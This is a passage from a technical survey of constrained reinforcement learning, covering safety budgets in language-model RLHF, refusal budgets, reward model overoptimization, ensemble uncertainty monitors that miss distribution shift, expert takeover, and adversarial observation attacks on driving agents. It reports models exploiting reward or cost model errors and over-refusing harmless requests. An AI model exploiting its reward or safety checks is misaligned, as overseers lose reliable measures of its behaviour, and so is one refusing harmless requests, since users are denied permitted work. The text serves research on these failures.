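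n is the number of test prompts, and t depends on the confidence required. If the bound is above the limit, the method returns no model. Suppose the average cost is −0.5, the standard deviation is 10 and the limit is 0. At 90% confidence, the bound is −0.30 with 4,000 test prompts, so the model passes. With 100 prompts, the bound is 0.79, so the model fails. Training uses a stricter version of the same bound to improve the model's chances of passing.

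In 30 runs with a permitted failure rate of 10%, HC-RLHF never returned an unsafe model. If the true failure rate were 10%, this would happen only about 4% of the time. In another test with one run per setting, HC-RLHF met all five limits, while Safe RLHF missed the two strictest. However, the bound covers only the average cost assigned by the cost model. The model that always explains the poison would easily pass with a limit of 0, since its bound with 4,000 prompts is about −2.9. The guarantee also assumes that users send the same mix of prompts as in the test.

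Other methods use the whole distribution of costs. *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation* (Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) introduces RAD, which sorts the new model's costs and a reference model's costs from lowest to highest and compares them rank by rank. RAD adds up the differences at the ranks where the new model's cost is lower and requires the total to exceed a threshold. The researchers report that RAD produces less harmful responses than Safe RLHF at a similar level of helpfulness.

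This total leaves out the ranks where the new model is worse. Suppose every response from the reference model has a cost of 5, while the new model's responses have a cost of 0 in 95% of cases and 100 in the rest. The total is 0.95 × 5 = 4.75, so the new model would pass a threshold of 4 even though its worst responses have far higher costs. RAD also has a safer version that gives more weight to the highest costs. With all the weight on the top 5%, the new model's total would be zero, which is below the threshold.

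Entesari and Fazlyab (2026), in *Beyond Average Safety*, limit how often a model gets worse. Their setting is supervised fine-tuning, where a model learns from example responses without reinforcement learning. For each of a set of safe example responses, they measure the degradation Δ, which is how far the response's log-probability has fallen since before fine-tuning. At most 5% of the examples may have a Δ above 0.1. Like a binary cost, this count has no useful gradient, so they replace it with a ramp that is never lower than the count:

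average of max(1 + 10(Δ − 0.1), 0) ≤ 0.05

With these settings, the expression inside the max simplifies to 10Δ. The constraint is therefore a budget of 0.005 on the average of max(Δ, 0), which prevents offsetting as RePO does. They report that the method consistently beat earlier defenses on three models, even when half of the fine-tuning data was harmful. But the 5% of examples that may get worse could all concern the same poison. If developers can identify such a class of prompts in advance, giving it a separate budget is the more direct solution.

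### Training without a critic

Training a language model with PPO takes a lot of memory. Safe RLHF has to run the language model, a frozen copy of the original model, the reward model, the cost model and two critics. Much of the recent work drops the critics. HC-RLHF, for example, generates two responses to each prompt and uses the score of one as the baseline for the other.

The most common method of this kind is group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which, as *Mitigating the Safety Alignment Tax with Null-Space Constrained Policy Optimization* (2025) recounts, came from the DeepSeekMath project. GRPO samples several responses to the same prompt and calculates each response's advantage from the group:

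advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

The group average replaces the critic's estimate of the score the model would normally get on this prompt. This works well for chatbots because each response is a complete episode with a score at the end. The reward and cost scores, the budget and the multiplier remain.

Girgis, de Schaetzen and colleagues (2026) point out in *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization* that simply subtracting λ times the cost from the reward does not work in GRPO. Suppose two responses to a harmful prompt have harm probabilities p of 0.2 and 0.6, and the reward is 1 − p. With λ = 0, the rewards are 0.8 and 0.4, and the advantages are +1 and −1. With λ = 4, the penalized rewards are 0 and −2, but the advantages are still +1 and −1 because dividing by the standard deviation cancels the multiplier. In Han's (2026) experiments with this method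 in *Safety as a Budget*, λ climbed above 3 without making the model any safer.

Girgis and colleagues instead normalize the reward and the cost separately and then combine them using λ. They report that this kept agents closer to their constraints in a grid world, a driving benchmark and a mathematical reasoning task, with equal or better task performance. *SafeDojo* (2026) uses the same approach to train robot agents inside a world model. One drawback is that λ no longer sets a fixed penalty per unit of cost. A pair of responses with costs of 0.01 and 0.02 has the same normalized costs as a pair with costs of 0.1 and 0.9. Han also tested subtracting the group average without rescaling, which avoids this problem.

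The multiplier can even be used without training the language model. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) calculates a single λ in advance. The model then writes several responses to each prompt, and the system picks the one with the best combination of reward and cost. The results came close to those of fine-tuning methods.

### Refusing harmless requests

A chatbot can avoid causing harm by refusing every request, and safety training often pushes models toward refusing too much. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) found that models are more likely to refuse a harmless question if its meaning is close to phrases the model learned to associate with refusal. Adding harmless training examples that resemble those phrases greatly reduced unnecessary refusals, and the models still resisted attempts to get around their safeguards.

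A constraint can also limit refusals directly. *Every Sample Counts* (2026) has one constraint on unsafe prompts and another against refusing safe ones. Han sets separate budgets of 10% for harmful answers to harmful requests and for refusals of harmless ones. Each budget has its own multiplier, so good behavior on one kind of request cannot make up for bad behavior on the other.

Han's first attempt failed because of the model that scored the responses. It put the average probability of refusal at 0.18 on harmless training prompts, when the true rate was 0.02. If the measured rate is too high by b, training settles at a true rate of

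budget − b

With a budget of 10% and a bias of 16 percentage points, the target is −6%, which no model can reach. So the multiplier on refusals kept rising, as in the earlier example of a budget that no policy can meet. The rising penalty pushed the model away from refusing anything, which also weakened its resistance to harmful requests.

Han corrected the scores using about 200 labeled responses for each kind of score. The penalty and the budget use the corrected scores, but the main reward uses the original ones because they rank responses more finely. The table shows averages over three training runs of a small model that reads text and images. The harm figures come from about 1,000 adversarial prompts, and the refusal figures come from 100 harmless prompts that look risky.

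| Training | Harmful answers | Refusals of harmless prompts |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO without a budget | 8.9% | 1.3% |
| Budgets with uncorrected scores | 7.6% | 2.7% |
| Budgets with corrected scores | 4.8% | 4.0% |

The corrected budgets nearly halved the harmful answers but added about three refusals per 100 harmless prompts. On a larger set of 400 harmless prompts, the refusal rate was at most 2%. The refusal budget of 10% had no effect on the final model, because refusals stayed well below it and its multiplier stayed near zero. The result shows that the correction removed a false alarm, but not that a refusal budget can restrain an overcautious model, which a tighter budget would test.

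Lowering the harm budget from 20% to 10% and then 5% in separate runs reduced the share of harmful answers to the test prompts from 12.0% to 7.6% and then 6.5%. The last figure exceeds the 5% budget, which applied only to the training prompts.

### Keeping a model from over-optimizing its reward

Constraints can also help keep the reward useful as a measure of quality. A reward model only approximates human judgment, and *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2023) studies how optimizing it too far lowers the true quality of responses. For example, a language model may learn to write long answers because they look more expert.

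Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*, treat this as a constrained problem. They trained GPT-2, an early language model, to continue everyday conversations. One reward measured how closely the model's wording matched a human reply, and the other measured whether the two replies had the same intent, such as asking a question. In place of human judgment, they used an evaluation score that averaged several other automatic measures. As training raised either reward, the evaluation score improved at first and then declined. They call the reward level where the decline begins a proxy point.

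Their most successful method reverses the usual roles of reward and constraint. The model is trained to stay as close as possible to the original GPT-2 while keeping each reward equal to its proxy point. Because each constraint is an equality, its multiplier can be negative. Suppose the proxy point for intent is 0.48. While the model scores 0.45, the multiplier rises and pushes the score up. If the score reaches 0.52, the multiplier falls, and once it is negative it pushes the score back down.

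This method achieved a higher evaluation score than ordinary PPO and stayed more stable when training lasted three times as long. Setting the targets 10% above or below the proxy points made the results worse. Because the two rewards are correlated, finding each proxy point separately gave less effective targets than finding them together.

The main difficulty is finding the proxy points, which took ten training runs. PPO got the same number of runs to tune its fixed weights, so the comparison was fair, but ten runs of a large model would be expensive. A variant that searches for the targets during a single run also performed well, but it may have started near a good target because the range of reasonable ones was small. Every version needs some access to the true objective, such as occasional human ratings.

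*Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) later adapted the method to a single reward model based on a language model and used that version as a baseline for a different remedy.

A language model can also exploit errors in its cost model, as an actor exploits a cost critic that underestimates danger. Stopping at a target cost does not prevent this, because a response can meet the target only because the cost model underestimates its cost. Safe RLHF reduces the problem by collecting new labels on the latest model's responses in each round, but its cost models still classified only about 85% of test responses correctly in the second and third rounds, down from 96% in the first.

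## Testing the agent under distribution shift

A budget limits an agent's average cost over the situations it meets in training. Under distribution shift, the agent later meets different situations, and the training budget does not limit its cost in them. Even a mild shift can matter, as when Han's language model exceeded its harm budget on new prompts.

A constraint can fail after training in at least five ways, which usually leave different traces in the logs. In the table, prediction error is the distance between the world model's predicted next state and the actual next state.

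| What goes wrong | Recorded cost | Fear signal | Other traces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risks change while the policy and λ stay frozen | higher wherever the change applies | unchanged | a lasting gap between predicted and recorded cost |
| The fear model or cost critic misjudges unfamiliar states | higher in certain places | low in those places | violations cluster in states that were rare in training |
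| The ensemble agrees on a wrong prediction | higher | low | little disagreement, high prediction error |
| A sensor fails | higher | often normal, because it uses the same readings | frozen readings, or sensors that contradict each other |
| Other agents act adversarially | higher in bursts | rises just before a collision | small gaps and hard braking |

### When the risks change

Suppose roadworks hide part of the junction described in the opening section, and the collision risk of going rises from 0.04 to 0.12. The trained car still goes one time in seven, so its collision rate is now 1/7 × 0.12 + 6/7 × 0.005, or about 0.021, which is over twice the budget. The average fear in the logs stays at 0.01 because the old fear model still predicts a risk of 0.04 for going and 0.005 for waiting. The multiplier λ doesn't reflect the change either, because it acts only during training.

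A hard limit of 0.01 on the collision risk of every crossing still holds after this change, because it never allowed the car to go. But if the risk of waiting also increases, reaching 0.02, a filter that relies on the old estimates still permits waiting, and the car collides at twice the allowed rate.

The change shows up in the collision record, but slowly. Over 100 crossings, the expected number of collisions rises from one to two, a difference that could easily be chance. Over 1,000 crossings, an alarm set at 16 collisions would go off about 5% of the time at the old rate and about 90% of the time at the new one.

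Kwon, Lamp and Feng (2026), in *Safety Generalization Under Distribution Shift in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, tested eight constrained algorithms in a diabetes simulator. They trained each policy to recommend insulin and meals for a single simulated patient, then tested it on other patients, whose bodies absorbed and responded to insulin differently in ways the agent could not observe. The targets were to keep blood glucose in the healthy range more than 80% of the time and to keep a clinical risk index below 5. Seven algorithms met both targets on the training patient, but none of the seven met either on the new patients. With PPO-Lagrangian, time in the healthy range fell from 85.3% to 75.2%. The test episodes lasted seven days instead of one, which may explain part of the drop.

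The proposed remedy is a shield that forecasts glucose for the policy's most likely actions and makes the dangerous ones less probable. In type 2 patients with an insulin pump, it raised time in range by about 14 percentage points, to 93% for PPO-Lagrangian and 95% for CPO. In type 2 patients without a pump, PPO-Lagrangian gained only 4 points, and glucose varied more. The shield also did little for PCPO, whose policy controlled glucose badly from the start, because the shield can only choose among actions that are already likely under the policy.

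Low glucose begins at 70 mg/dL, and the shield acts on forecasts below 80. If a forecast overestimates glucose by more than 10 mg/dL with probability at most α, the shield guarantees that a permitted action leads to low glucose within the forecast period with probability at most α. The guarantee applies to each decision separately, so with 100 decisions a day and α at 1%, about one bad forecast a day is still possible. The tested shield is also less strict than the theorem assumes, because it discourages risky actions without forbidding them and pauses its forecasts when glucose is between 60 and 80.

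The larger question is whether the forecasts stay accurate for an unfamiliar patient. The forecasting model has an advantage over a frozen fear model because it adapts to each patient using recent readings. Kwon and colleagues acknowledge that an unannounced meal or acute stress could still make its forecasts wrong.

### When the models misjudge the danger

A cost critic, like the intrinsic fear classifier, learns only about the states in its training data, so its estimates for other states can be far too high or too low. *Safe and Generalizable Hierarchical Multi-Agent RL via Constraint Manifold Control* (2026) trained teams of three simulated robots and then added more robots without enlarging the map. The comparison methods became unsafe as the map grew crowded, while the paper's own method remained safe.

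A binary collision cost ignores near misses, so a policy may learn to pass very close to every obstacle and then hit obstacles that are slightly larger. *Positive Safety Margins from Artificial Potential Field Reward Augmentation* (2026) makes this point about obstacles whose size the agent cannot observe. Meeting a cost limit with obstacles of the training size does not guarantee a margin with larger ones, and a safety filter does not help if it doesn't know the size either. A graded cost would at least encourage the policy to stay farther from obstacles.

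Designers often hope that an ensemble will flag such cases by disagreeing. Khan and Šiljak (2026), in *Nothing to Disagree About*, tested this with three networks that predict how a block moves when a simulated robot pushes it. They changed the conditions partway through each of 200 runs and compared each run with an otherwise identical one without the change. The table shows the factor by which each quantity changed for predictions one step ahead.

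| Change | Error in the block's predicted position | Prediction error that the robot can measure | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slippery floor | 2.79 | 2.08 | 0.77 |
| Much higher friction between pusher and block | 1.45 | 1.30 | 1.07 |
| Unexpected shove, at the step when it happens | 11.2 | 5.08 | 1.00 |

On the slippery floor, the predictions became much worse while the networks agreed more closely. An alarm tuned to go off in 5% of ordinary runs went off in only 2% of slippery runs. A change in lighting, which doesn't affect the physics, raised disagreement more than any change in friction.

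This happens because the networks don't use the block's response to earlier pushes, which is where a slippery floor would show. Khan and Šiljak found this by altering the networks' inputs, which give the pusher's speed as a number but show the block only in images. All three networks miss the same evidence, so adding more networks would probably not help. Neither disagreement nor the average spread that SAGE uses can detect a change that every network misses. The measurable prediction error does detect it, but one step too late to prevent the first mistake.

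An ensemble can also rank its errors well while badly understating their size. *Right Ranking, Wrong Scale* (Singh, 2026) examined a published world model for a four-legged robot. Over 100-step rollouts, the ensemble's disagreement and its error had a rank correlation of 0.90. But the true value fell within one standard deviation of the prediction only 4.6% of the time, rather than the expected 68%. If the errors followed a bell curve, the predicted standard deviation would be about 17 times too small.

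One reason is that the released code gives every network the ensemble's average prediction as its next input, which keeps the networks' predictions from diverging as their errors grow. When Singh let each network continue from its own predictions, the figure rose to 33%. Rescaling the spread for each prediction length restored the 68% but did not correct the estimates of larger errors. Singh tested only one robot with one gait and did not train a policy on the model.

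A score that only ranks situations may be good enough for a takeover threshold, because a designer can set the threshold by trial. But a budget F₀ on average fear needs the right scale, because an uncertainty term that is many times too small lets the agent meet the budget too easily.

*Game-Theoretic Risk-Shaped Reinforcement Learning for Safe Autonomous Driving* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2025), an earlier paper by some of SAGE's researchers, includes disagreement in its risk score. The score uses the total variance described earlier, although another equation in the paper averages the spreads as SAGE does. The system also shortens its rollouts when uncertainty is high. Both features help only when the uncertainty responds to the distribution shift.

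Calibration can correct the scale if the designer has data from the new conditions. A threshold calibrated only on familiar data can't be relied on to keep its false-alarm rate in those conditions. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (2025) describes a filter that steers a robot away from states where its world model is too uncertain, and lists calibrating the uncertainty threshold as one of the method's two main practical difficulties.

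### Faulty sensors and hostile traffic

The best policy usually uses its whole budget, which leaves no room for sensor errors. Suppose a faulty sensor makes the junction car go in one of every ten crossings where it would have waited. The car now goes in 23% of crossings instead of 14%, and its collision rate rises from 0.010 to 0.013. Its average reward also rises, from 6.57 to 6.91, so anyone who monitors only the reward will see an improvement.

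*On the Robustness of Safe Reinforcement Learning under Observational Perturbations* (2022) shows formally that optimal constrained policies are vulnerable to deliberately perturbed observations. In *Vulnerability Analysis for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Zhu, Jiang and Kong (2026) studied teams in which an attacker slightly alters what a few agents observe. The team's safety cost rose substantially while its task reward stayed normal. They also derived an upper bound on the rise in cost. The bound grows in proportion to the size of the observation errors and to the square of the number of affected agents, so going from one affected agent to three could raise it ninefold.

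These attackers know the agents' policies and choose the most harmful errors, so the results describe a worst case. Ordinary sensor noise would usually do less damage.

If the agent calculates its cost from its own sensors, a sensor fault can make the recorded cost look normal, so the collision record should come from a separate source. Episodes that end early can also hide a sensor failure by lowering the episode cost. An agent with 25 violations in 1,000 steps has a higher episode cost than one that crashes at step 100 after 20 violations, but the second has eight times as many violations per step. *Demonstration-Guided Observation Attacks on Black-Box Safe Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Robotic Systems* (2026) therefore reports the violation rate per step and the share of episodes that end early, along with the episode cost.

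Cars that share information can spread errors to one another. *Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Against Adversarial Attacks for Cooperative Self-Driving Vehicles* (Wang, Wang and Aouf, 2025) describes how false observations in one car at a simulated intersection can set off a chain of collisions, because the other cars react to its behavior and also use its data. The log from one of those other cars would show sudden danger but no fault in that car, so investigators need synchronized logs from all the cars.

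### Handing control to an expert

SAGE responds to unfamiliar danger by handing control to its expert. Curiosity sets the level of fear at which this happens:

τ = τ_max − ρ(C) × (τ_max − τ_min)

C is curiosity, measured as prediction error, and ρ rescales it to between 0 and 1 using a running average of recent values. Suppose τ_max is 0.5 and τ_min is 0.2. In a familiar place with ρ = 0.1, the threshold is 0.47, and a fear of 0.35 leaves the agent in control. In an unfamiliar place with ρ = 0.8, the threshold is 0.26, and the same fear hands control to the expert. The expert then keeps control for a short period, which prevents rapid switching when fear is near the threshold.

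Prediction error rose on Khan and Šiljak's slippery floor, so this design should react to changed physics even when the uncertainty estimate does not. However, curiosity can lower the threshold only to τ_min, so nobody takes over if the world model misses a hazard completely and fear stays below 0.2. The running average may also be a weakness. If the floor stays slippery, high prediction errors may soon count as normal and the threshold may rise again.

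The agent also learns from each takeover. It imitates the expert's action with a weight of

exp(Q(s, expert's action) − Q(s, agent's action))

The weight is 7.4 if the critic values the expert's action 2 points higher, and 0.37 if it values that action 1 point lower. This weighting protects the agent from copying a poor expert if the critic is right. Right after a shift, the critic's estimates still come from the old conditions, so it may undervalue the maneuver the agent needs to learn.

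*Real-world Reinforcement Learning from Suboptimal Interventions* (2025) handles imperfect experts without relying on the critic in this way. It limits how far the policy may depart from the human's actions and loosens the limit in states where those actions vary widely. A separate multiplier for each state enforces the limit. This works if people act inconsistently when they are unsure, but it would preserve a mistake they make every time.

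Handing over control requires an expert who is available, competent in the new conditions and quick enough. If a car is moving at 8 meters per second, a person who needs two seconds to respond starts braking 16 meters closer to the hazard.

### SAGE's driving tests

In the test closest to a real shift, Hu and colleagues trained agents for 1,000 episodes on one long simulated route with junctions, a roundabout and a highway merge. They then switched to another route for 500 episodes and added buses, fire trucks, police cars and ambulances. After the switch, FNI-RL and an ordinary SAC agent succeeded less often, collided more often and ran more red lights. SAGE's performance dropped less and recovered faster. Its average fear and takeover frequency rose immediately after the switch and later declined.

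SAGE's expert on the new route was a policy that the researchers had already trained on that route, while FNI-RL and SAC had no such help. The experiment therefore shows that SAGE can recognize when to ask for help and can learn from a competent driver, but not how it would manage on a route that no available expert knows. The comparison would have been fairer if all three agents had received the same expert demonstrations.

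The Waymo tests described earlier measured the differences on 100 held-out scenes. Surrounding vehicles follow their recorded paths in the normal version, while a program changes those paths in the adversarial version to create risky behavior, such as sudden cut-ins. The table gives the percentage of scenes with a collision, averaged over five training runs.

| Agent | Normal, training scenes | Normal, held-out scenes | Adversarial, training scenes | Adversarial, held-out scenes |
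|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAC | 18.9 | 21.2 | 39.2 | 43.8 |
| FNI-RL | 9.8 | 12.4 | 24.7 | 29.0 |
| SAGE | 4.8 | 8.8 | 9.1 | 13.2 |

On held-out scenes, adversarial traffic more than doubled the collision rates of SAC and FNI-RL and raised SAGE's by half. FNI-RL's fear constraint helped less in adversarial traffic, where FNI-RL had 34% fewer collisions than SAC, compared with 42% fewer in normal traffic. SAGE averaged 7.9 meters per second in the adversarial scenes, compared with 8.1 for FNI-RL and 8.4 for SAC, so its lower collision rate did not come from driving very slowly.

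The difference between SAGE and FNI-RL in normal traffic is about four scenes in 100, which could partly be chance. Testing five training runs on the same 100 scenes does not give 500 independent trials, because a difficult scene is likely to be difficult in every run. The 16-point difference in adversarial traffic is much more convincing. But SAGE's training included adversarial versions of the training scenes, so the held-out adversarial scenes were new examples of a kind of traffic it had already seen.

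Another test used the CARLA driving simulator, where a pedestrian stepped out from behind a parked truck. The agent's scanner could not detect the pedestrian until late, and the agent chose an action only every half second. The expert in this test had learned from human demonstrations and corrections. An ordinary Q-learning agent still collided after long training, while SAGE collided early on but later drove more safely. The test shows that SAGE can learn from a rare event with help, but because it met the same hazard repeatedly, the test does not show that its world model would give a warning the first time.

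Hu and colleagues also ran a small ground robot in four indoor layouts, two with fixed obstacles and two with a moving obstacle, with 20 trials per method in each. SAGE reached the goal in all 80 trials. HG-DAgger, which learns from human interventions, succeeded in 70 and SAC in 47. A conventional path planner succeeded in all 40 trials with fixed obstacles but in only 18 of the 40 with a moving obstacle. The comparison did not include FNI-RL.

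In one layout, the researchers fine-tuned SAGE over nine rounds of practice with the moving obstacle. The expert usually stopped abruptly when the obstacle cut across, but the agent eventually learned to pass behind it. These trials suggest that SAGE can adapt to known layouts on real hardware. Even with no failures in 20 trials, the 95% upper confidence bound on the failure rate in a layout is almost 14%.

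### From simulation to hardware

Most agents train in simulators, so they first face distribution shift when they run on real hardware. Developers usually prepare them with domain randomization, which varies properties such as friction and mass during training. If the budget limits the average cost across these variations, the cost can still exceed the budget in some of them, and the real machine may resemble one of those.

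As, Qu and colleagues (2025), in *SPiDR*, show how simulation errors can add up:

real cost ≤ average simulated cost + (γL / (1 − γ)) × average mismatch

The mismatch is the distance between the simulated and real next states, and L measures how sharply future cost changes with the state. With γ = 0.99, the factor γ/(1 − γ) is 99, so a small mismatch at every step can push the agent over its cost budget even if it stays well under that budget in simulation.

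Nobody knows the mismatch between the simulator and the real machine before running the machine, so SPiDR substitutes a quantity that can be calculated in simulation. At each step, it runs the same action in several simulators with different physical properties and measures the variance of the next states. It adds a multiple of this variance to the cost and trains with the usual budget. The agent then avoids maneuvers whose outcome depends heavily on properties the designer is unsure of.

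As and colleagues tested SPiDR on a remote-controlled race car, with five trials per policy, and on a four-legged robot, with ten. Domain randomization alone met the budget in simulation but greatly exceeded it on both machines, while SPiDR stayed within it. SPiDR also earned more reward on the race car than the randomized policy, which drove too fast and overshot the target. The four-legged robot completed every trial without a fall under SPiDR, but followed commands in only 12% of trials under RAMU, an earlier robust method with default settings.

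The proof assumes that the variance, times a suitable constant, is at least as large as the true mismatch. This is plausible if the real machine lies close to the range of simulated ones, but it may fail if every simulator leaves out the same effect, because they could then agree and all be wrong, like the networks on the slippery floor. In one simulated race-car test, the training simulator did leave out some effects, and SPiDR was the only method that met the budget. That result is encouraging, but it depends on the missing effects mattering most where the simulators already disagreed. A few trials per machine also give little evidence about rare accidents.

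### Training for the worst case

A robust constrained Markov decision process replaces the single environment with a set of plausible ones, called the uncertainty set. *Mirror Descent Policy Optimisation for Robust Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (2025) traces the idea to work on robust decision problems from 2005, to which researchers added constraints around 2020. The objective is

maximize over π: min over P of J_r(π, P), subject to max over P of J_c(π, P) ≤ d

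where P is any environment in the set. The worst environment for reward need not be the worst for cost, which makes the problem harder to solve. *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* (2025) gives aging equipment and mechanical failure as reasons to want such a policy.

Suppose the designer believes that the risk of going at the junction lies between 0.04 and 0.12. The policy must meet the budget at 0.12, so the car goes in only one of every 23 crossings and earns 6.17. If the true risk is still 0.04, the collision rate is 0.0065, and the car has given up 0.40 of reward per crossing for protection it did not need. If the set of possible risks also includes a waiting risk of 0.02, no mixture of going and waiting meets the budget. The designer has to guess a set that includes the true risks but still leaves a policy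 that meets the budget.

Similar methods guard against false observations instead of changed physics. *TCRL* (2026) trains a critic to estimate the highest cost that could follow from any observation error up to a fixed size, and requires that estimate to stay within the cost budget. The guarantee does not cover the much larger errors that a sensor can produce when it fails completely.

Adversarial training uses another agent to find the difficult cases. Fan, Wei and colleagues (2025) argue in *Robust Driving Control for Autonomous Vehicles* that many adversaries are given the wrong goal, because one that tries to lower the driver's reward may succeed by making the ride slow or uncomfortable. Their adversary earns reward only from collisions and can plan over several steps. The driving agent's actions must have a low estimated collision risk when observations are accurate, and must stay similar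 when the adversary alters those observations. Without such constraints, an agent that trains under constant attack can come to treat false observations as normal and drive worse in ordinary traffic.

Fan and colleagues report a success rate at least 27.9% higher than that of earlier methods. The similarity constraint may have a drawback, because a small change in an observation can also be the first sign of a real hazard, such as a pedestrian's foot at the edge of a truck. In general, adversarial training protects against the kinds of trouble its adversary can produce.

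A policy that does well under the perturbations it trained with may still fail under others. *Robust Peak-cost Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trains an agent to balance a pole while gravity varies randomly, and shows that the agent learns under both small and large variation. Training it under small variation and testing it under large variation would be a stricter test.

### Updating λ after deployment

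The designer could also let λ keep changing after deployment. An ordinary policy does not use λ once training ends, so this requires either further training or a policy that takes λ as an input. *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2021) makes λ an input by treating it as part of the state. The agent learns how to act at every value of λ, and the usual update rule keeps adjusting λ. *Multi-agent assignment via state augmented reinforcement learning* (2024) uses the same approach for teams of agents in deployment.

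This approach works well at the junction. The car has learned to go when λ is below about 114 and to wait otherwise. With the step size of 1,000 used earlier and the new risk of 0.12, λ rises by 110 each time the car goes and falls by 5 each time it waits. The car therefore waits for 22 rounds after each time it goes, and its average collision rate is exactly 0.01, even though it never trained with the new risk.

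The updates must use recorded collisions. If they use the old fear model, each round in which the car goes raises λ by only 30, and the car continues to go one time in seven. Each round also needs enough crossings to measure a collision rate, so the system learns about the new danger from real crashes. The method therefore suits frequent, mild costs, such as a slightly overheated room. It cannot help if waiting has a risk of 0.02, because no policy then meets the budget.

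### A test procedure

Before testing, the designer should freeze the policy, λ and every threshold, and write down the claim being tested, for example "fewer than 1% of trips end in a collision". If λ or the policy will keep changing in use, the test should include those updates. If an expert can take over from the agent, the designer should run one test with takeovers and one without, because a low collision rate may be due mostly to the expert.

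The table of failures at the start of this section suggests a minimum set of shifts to test: changed physics or traffic, unfamiliar places, missing or false sensor readings, and other road users who behave badly. Testers should apply each shift at several strengths, including some beyond anything in training, first alone and then in combination with others. Running every agent from the same starting states, with and without the shift, makes the comparison much more precise, as in Khan and Šiljak's experiment.

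A higher collision rate after a shift can mean that the agent is unprepared or that the new conditions are harder. In one of the driving scenarios in *Game-Theoretic Risk-Shaped Reinforcement Learning*, FNI-RL's collision rate during training was 9% in lighter traffic and 11% in denser traffic. To separate the two explanations, the designer can train a second agent on the new conditions. If only the second agent meets the budget, the original agent was unprepared for the shift. If neither does, the budget may be impossible to meet in the new conditions.

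The designer should test the warning signals separately. For each shift, this means comparing how often the fear signal or the disagreement alarm goes off before a violation with how often it goes off in ordinary conditions. The alarm on the slippery floor, at 2% against 5%, would have failed this test.

The number of trials depends on the claim. If the true violation rate is p, the chance of n independent trials without a violation is (1 − p)ⁿ. For p = 1%, this falls below 5% at n = 299, so about 300 trials without a violation support a rate below 1% at 95% confidence. A quick approximation is 3 divided by the claimed rate. Violations do not rule out the claim, but they raise the number of trials required:

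| Violations observed | Trials to support a rate below 1% | Trials to support a rate below 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 299 | about 3,000 |
| 1 | 473 | about 4,740 |
| 2 | 628 | about 6,290 |

The designer must fix the number of trials in advance, since adding trials until the result looks good makes the confidence figure meaningless. Repeating ten scenes 30 times each does not give 300 independent trials. A policy chosen from several saved ones needs a fresh test. If ten policies all have a true violation rate of 1%, the chance that at least one completes 299 trials without a violation is about 40%.

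To pass reliably, an agent also has to be considerably safer than the claim being tested. With a true violation rate of 0.5%, it has only a 22% chance of completing 299 trials without a violation, and with a rate of 0.1% it has a 74% chance. A policy trained to use its whole 1% budget will almost always fail, even without any shift. The designer should therefore train with a tighter budget than the one to be demonstrated, or plan a longer test that allows some violations.

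The result applies to the mix of conditions in the test. If 5% of the trials take place at blind junctions, 300 trials include only about 15 there, and 15 trials without a violation are compatible with a violation rate of up to 18% at those junctions. Each condition that matters needs its own 300 trials, or as many as its claimed rate requires.
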